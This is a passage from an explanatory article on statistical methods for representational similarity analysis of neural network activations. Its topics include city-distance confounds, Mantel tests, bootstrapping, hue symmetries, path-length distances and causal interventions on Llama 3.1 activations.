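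Choosing cities in this way can introduce a new confound. The third set has three cities in the South Pacific and three in the far north, and any two cities in the same group are closer on the globe than any two in different groups. If a model stored only whether a city is northern or southern, its distances would still have a rank correlation of 0.85 with great-circle distance. A real study would therefore need to include "same region" as a rival distance and use many more cities, including some between the two groups. It should also check that the model has learned where the cities are, since few texts mention Apia or Nuuk.

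The same check would have shown that the numbers from 101 to 120 cannot distinguish a linear number line from a logarithmic one. For the night sky, it would favour objects on either side of the chart's edge. Berdnikov and Liokumovich partly left these out when they compared a sphere with a flat chart.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested the same six kinds of network on judgements of faces from 864 people. With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly, but faces chosen to make the networks disagree separated several of them. With photorealistic faces, even random pairs were varied enough to identify a best network, but it was a different one, trained to identify people in photographs. The best network can therefore depend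 on the kind of item, so a study of unusual cities should repeat the comparison on ordinary ones, even if the networks differ less there.

### Fixing the layer and the prompt

A researcher who tries 32 layers and several prompts, then reports each rival's best score, will get scores that are too high, and one rival could score highest by chance. Golan and colleagues avoided this by scoring each person's judgements with the layer that best predicted everyone else's. In a study of cities, the researcher could choose the layer and prompt on one set of cities and score the rivals on another. Reporting the scores at every layer is also fair if all rivals are scored at the same layers.

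Some targets have an adjustable parameter, such as the exponent β of a power-law number line or the constant added for crossing a border. For these, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends cross-validation, in which the researcher fits the parameter on some items and scores the target on distances among the others. This takes at least six items, because the smallest useful test set has three.

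Variation between sentences can also bias the distances, because an average over a few sentences still contains some of this variation, which tends to push two averages apart. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that if the variation is independent and equally large for every item, all squared distances grow by the same amount and keep their order. Otherwise, the order can change. The greater variation that Cacioli found for small numbers could therefore stretch the distances between them and make a linear number line look more logarithmic, though probably only slightly, since most of the difference came from the sentences' average effects.

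A cross-validated distance removes the bias. The researcher splits the sentences into two halves, A and B, and computes

(xᵢᴬ − xⱼᴬ) · (xᵢᴮ − xⱼᴮ),

where xᵢᴬ is the average activation for item i in half A. If the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average. The result estimates a squared distance, although it can be negative for items that are very close.

### Why 325 distances are not 325 measurements

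Cacioli's 26 numbers give 325 distances, but these come from only 26 average activations. If the activation for 7 is unusual, all 25 distances from 7 change together. A correlation of 0.11 would be significant at the 5% level with 325 independent measurements, but with 26 it would have to be 0.39. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend scores that correct for the dependence between entries, and note that one of them is equivalent to a common version of CKA when the noise is the same everywhere.

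The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases, accounts for the dependence by shuffling whole items. The researcher computes the correlation between the two matrices, then shuffles the item labels of one matrix and computes the correlation again. Each item's row and column move together. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of correlations at least as high as the original. Four items have only 24 arrangements, so even a perfect match cannot have a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042.

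The test assumes that the items would be interchangeable if the two matrices were unrelated. This is often false for cities because nearby cities have similar climates, languages and incomes. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly over a map. When the variation was smoothest, tests at the 5% level gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases, and in up to 55% with 200 places. Shuffling removes the smoothness along with any relationship, so the test compares smooth data with unrealistically patchy data.

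Guillot and Rousset consider the simple test suitable for checking whether one quantity varies with location, provided the quantity's statistical behaviour is the same across the map. The test therefore gives reasonable evidence that activations depend on where cities are, but much weaker evidence that they depend on something else that varies smoothly, such as climate. A small p-value also does not show which distance fits best, since distances on the globe and on the raw plane could both easily produce one.

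### Testing the difference between two scores

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends comparing two rival distances by bootstrapping over items (here, cities). The researcher draws as many cities as there are in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then rebuilds the matrices, leaving out the distance between any city and its own copy, and records the difference between the two rivals' scores. If one rival scores higher in nearly all of several thousand such samples, its lead probably extends to other cities of the same kind.

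The difference is usually more certain than either score, because a lucky sample of cities tends to raise both. Suppose both scores have a standard error of 0.08 and their correlation across samples is 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then

0.08 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.036.

A lead of 0.10 would be almost three standard errors, even though the error bars of the two scores overlap.

A rival can score highest in this comparison and still be wrong, as the logarithmic line did in the earlier example of a network with square-root spacing. A noise ceiling helps to detect this by estimating the highest score any target could reach. Golan and colleagues computed a lower bound on the ceiling by predicting each person's judgements from the average of everyone else's, and an upper bound by including that person in the average.

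A language model's activations for a fixed prompt don't vary, so a researcher has to decide what counts as noise. One option is to treat the carrier sentences like participants and compute an activation matrix for each. If each sentence's matrix correlates at only 0.60 with the average of the others, a target that scores 0.55 captures most of what is stable across sentences. If they correlate at 0.95, a score of 0.55 leaves a lot unexplained, even if every rival target scores lower.

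### Controlling for confounds

Partial correlation, which Igali and Shamoi used for colour categories, subtracts a straight-line fit to a confound from each of the two matrices and correlates what is left. Variance partitioning gives a fuller account by predicting the activation distances from target A alone, from B alone and from both. The variance that only A explains is R²(A and B) − R²(B), and the variance that A and B share is R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B).

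Neither method works well if the targets are nearly the same. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.98, and the activation distances correlate at 0.70 with A and 0.69 with B. A and B then share 47.6% of the variance in the activation distances, while A alone explains 1.4% and B alone explains 0.04%. If the correlation with B were 0.71, A alone would explain 0.04% and B alone 1.5%. A change of 0.02, which could easily be noise, reverses the conclusion. Choosing items on which A and B disagree helps more than using a more elaborate regression.

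Partial correlation does not fix the Mantel test either. When Guillot and Rousset controlled for geographical distance, false-positive rates stayed high because the regression left most of the smooth variation in place. In a simulation with real elevations at 196 places in Cameroon, a test at the 5% level gave false positives 27.5% of the time.

Ecologists often use the partial test to ask whether genetic differences follow how hard it is to travel between places, after controlling for distance. Testing whether activations follow travel time, after controlling for great-circle distance, would have the same form, so a small p-value would be weak evidence that they do.

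### Nine hues and two different questions

Some sets of colours cannot separate the rival distances. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, analysed nine evenly spaced hues from a published experiment, all at full saturation and value. They trained linear probes on activations from twelve vision models to predict the colours' coordinates in the HSV cylinder, in CIELAB and in a cone-opponent space. The best R² was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all three. For these colours, the three sets of coordinates were almost linear transformations of one another, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 after the best linear match. Even the raw pixel values gave an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. High accuracy on these nine colours is therefore not evidence for any of the three spaces.

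Xu and Kanan's main concern is a separate question, the one behind Kawakita and colleagues' matching rates: whether the distances alone reveal which item in one table corresponds to which item in another. The matching method looks for the relabelling π that minimises

Σ (D¹ᵢⱼ − D²π(i)π(j))²,

where D¹ and D² are the two distance tables. On the HSV hue circle, moving all nine hues along by one place leaves every distance unchanged. So does reversing their order. Eighteen relabellings therefore fit exactly as well as each other, and no algorithm can find the right one from the distances alone.

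To detect this problem in advance, Xu and Kanan calculate the smallest mismatch produced by any relabelling that moves at least half of the items a long way. This is zero for the nine hues under HSV, and 0.33 for the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used. The smallest mismatch across all wrong relabellings would be misleading, because a large set usually contains two almost identical colours that can swap places with little effect.

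Adding more hues doesn't help if they are evenly spaced. The cost stayed at zero for every number of hues from 6 to 72, and increasing the number of matching attempts 64-fold made almost no difference. Varying saturation and value did help, because rotating the hue circle then no longer preserves the distances. The same problem would affect the twelve months if they were evenly spaced around a circle. It would also affect evenly spaced numbers on a line, because reversing their order preserves the distances.

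Xu and Kanan then chose nine new colours whose distances are far from symmetrical in the three colour spaces, without using any model's activations. They took 93 sets of activations from the twelve vision models, split the units in each set into two halves, and tried to match the colours between the halves. The match was severely wrong in 75% of cases with the original hues, 15% with random colours and 2% with the new colours. The models' own distances between the original hues were not perfectly symmetrical, so near symmetry seems to be enough to cause frequent failures.

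Colours that are good for matching items are not necessarily good for choosing between colour spaces. Across 3,000 random sets of nine colours, a measure of how well each set separates the spaces, based on Golan and colleagues' method, had a correlation of −0.02 with the penalty for a wrong relabelling. Colours optimised to separate the spaces were no better than random ones for matching. In ordinary RSA, the researcher already knows which activation belongs to which colour, so doesn't need to match them and should choose items by how well they separate the target matrices.

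### When the same information gives different distances

Symmetry can cause problems in RSA even when all the labels are known. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a network of four units that represents positions on a circle, which we can take to be hues. Each unit has a preferred hue, and the four preferred hues are 90° apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred hue and the hue shown, or zero if the cosine is negative.

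Suppose a researcher tests this network with hues at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If these are the units' preferred hues, each hue activates one unit and every pair of activations is √2 apart, so the distances don't show that the hues form a circle. If the preferred hues are all shifted by 45°, each test hue activates two units, and neighbouring hues share one of them. Neighbours are then 1 apart and opposite hues √2 apart, which matches four evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear probe can recover every hue perfectly from either network.

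A low RSA score against a hue circle could therefore come from where the units happen to be centred. With 36 evenly spaced test hues, a 10° shift moves the whole table by one hue, so its correlation with a hue circle cannot change. More hues make the score more reliable here, though they would not help with Xu and Kanan's matching problem. However, the activation matrices of two networks that differ by such a shift could still differ.

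The two networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all hues alike. Colour naming is not such a task, because some names cover a much wider range of hues than others. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also find that such representations can drift during training, so the distances can change while the network continues to perform the same task.

### Straight lines and distances along a curve

The theorem of Modell and colleagues is a reason to test path lengths through the activations as well as straight-line distances. On a perfect circle or sphere, the choice does not affect rank correlation, because both distances rank pairs of points in the same order. The choice matters when the activations lie on a curve that folds or twists.

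A researcher can estimate path lengths from a graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours, as Modell and colleagues did, or to every item within a chosen distance. With too few links, the graph splits into separate pieces and some distances become infinite. With too many, routes can cut between parts of the curve that are not directly connected.

Suppose the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve, with neighbouring years one unit apart, and the graph contains one such shortcut, a link of length 1 between 1910 and 1990. The path from 1900 to 1999 shrinks from 99 units to 20, and 1,670 of the 4,950 path lengths, about a third, become shorter.

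Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, illustrate the effect with 40 points on a curve shaped like a figure eight. In one version the curve touches itself in the middle, and in the other the two strands are slightly apart. The straight-line distances are nearly the same in both versions, but many path lengths differ. A researcher should therefore try several numbers of neighbours and report whether the ranking of the rival distances changes. Lin and Kriegeskorte do not recommend replacing ordinary distances in general, so reporting both kinds also makes sense.

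Wurgaft and colleagues avoided false links by fitting a smooth curve through the average activations in the known order of the items. This works even when distant parts of the curve come close together, but the method cannot test that order because it assumes it.

They also studied a network that predicts the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. The curve of activations folds back, so the activations for opposite ends of the track are close together. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The researchers computed the outputs, which were probabilities, from the distances between activations, so part of this agreement comes from the method itself. A nearest-neighbour graph might have linked the two ends of the track and missed the order of positions altogether.

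### Does the model use the distances?

A high RSA score shows that a target matches the activations, but the rest of the network might not use the feature that the target describes. To test this, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the target predicts.

Wurgaft and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, moving its activations either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. At each point, they measured how far the output probabilities were from the curve of the model's normal outputs. The total deviation over a path was on average 2.8 times as large for straight lines as for paths along the fitted curve. For days of the week, it was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 along the fitted curve.

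They also worked backwards, starting from a normal sequence of outputs, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, as the table of R² values shows.

| Task | Activations found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
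| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on where its activation lies along the curve. But the search was restricted to 32 dimensions of the space in which the researchers fitted the curve, so it could not have found very different solutions elsewhere. The activations also came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, and the correct answer was always one of the items on the curve. Activations that late may resemble the output probabilities simply because the model is about to produce them. The distances could have much less influence on what the model writes when a city is mentioned in passing or a colour word appears in a story.

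The experiment also compared curves with straight lines, not rival distances in the world. A similar intervention could compare the linear and logarithmic number lines. If a researcher moved an activation halfway along the length of the curve from 1 to 100, the model should output about 50 if its number line is linear and about 10 if it is logarithmic.
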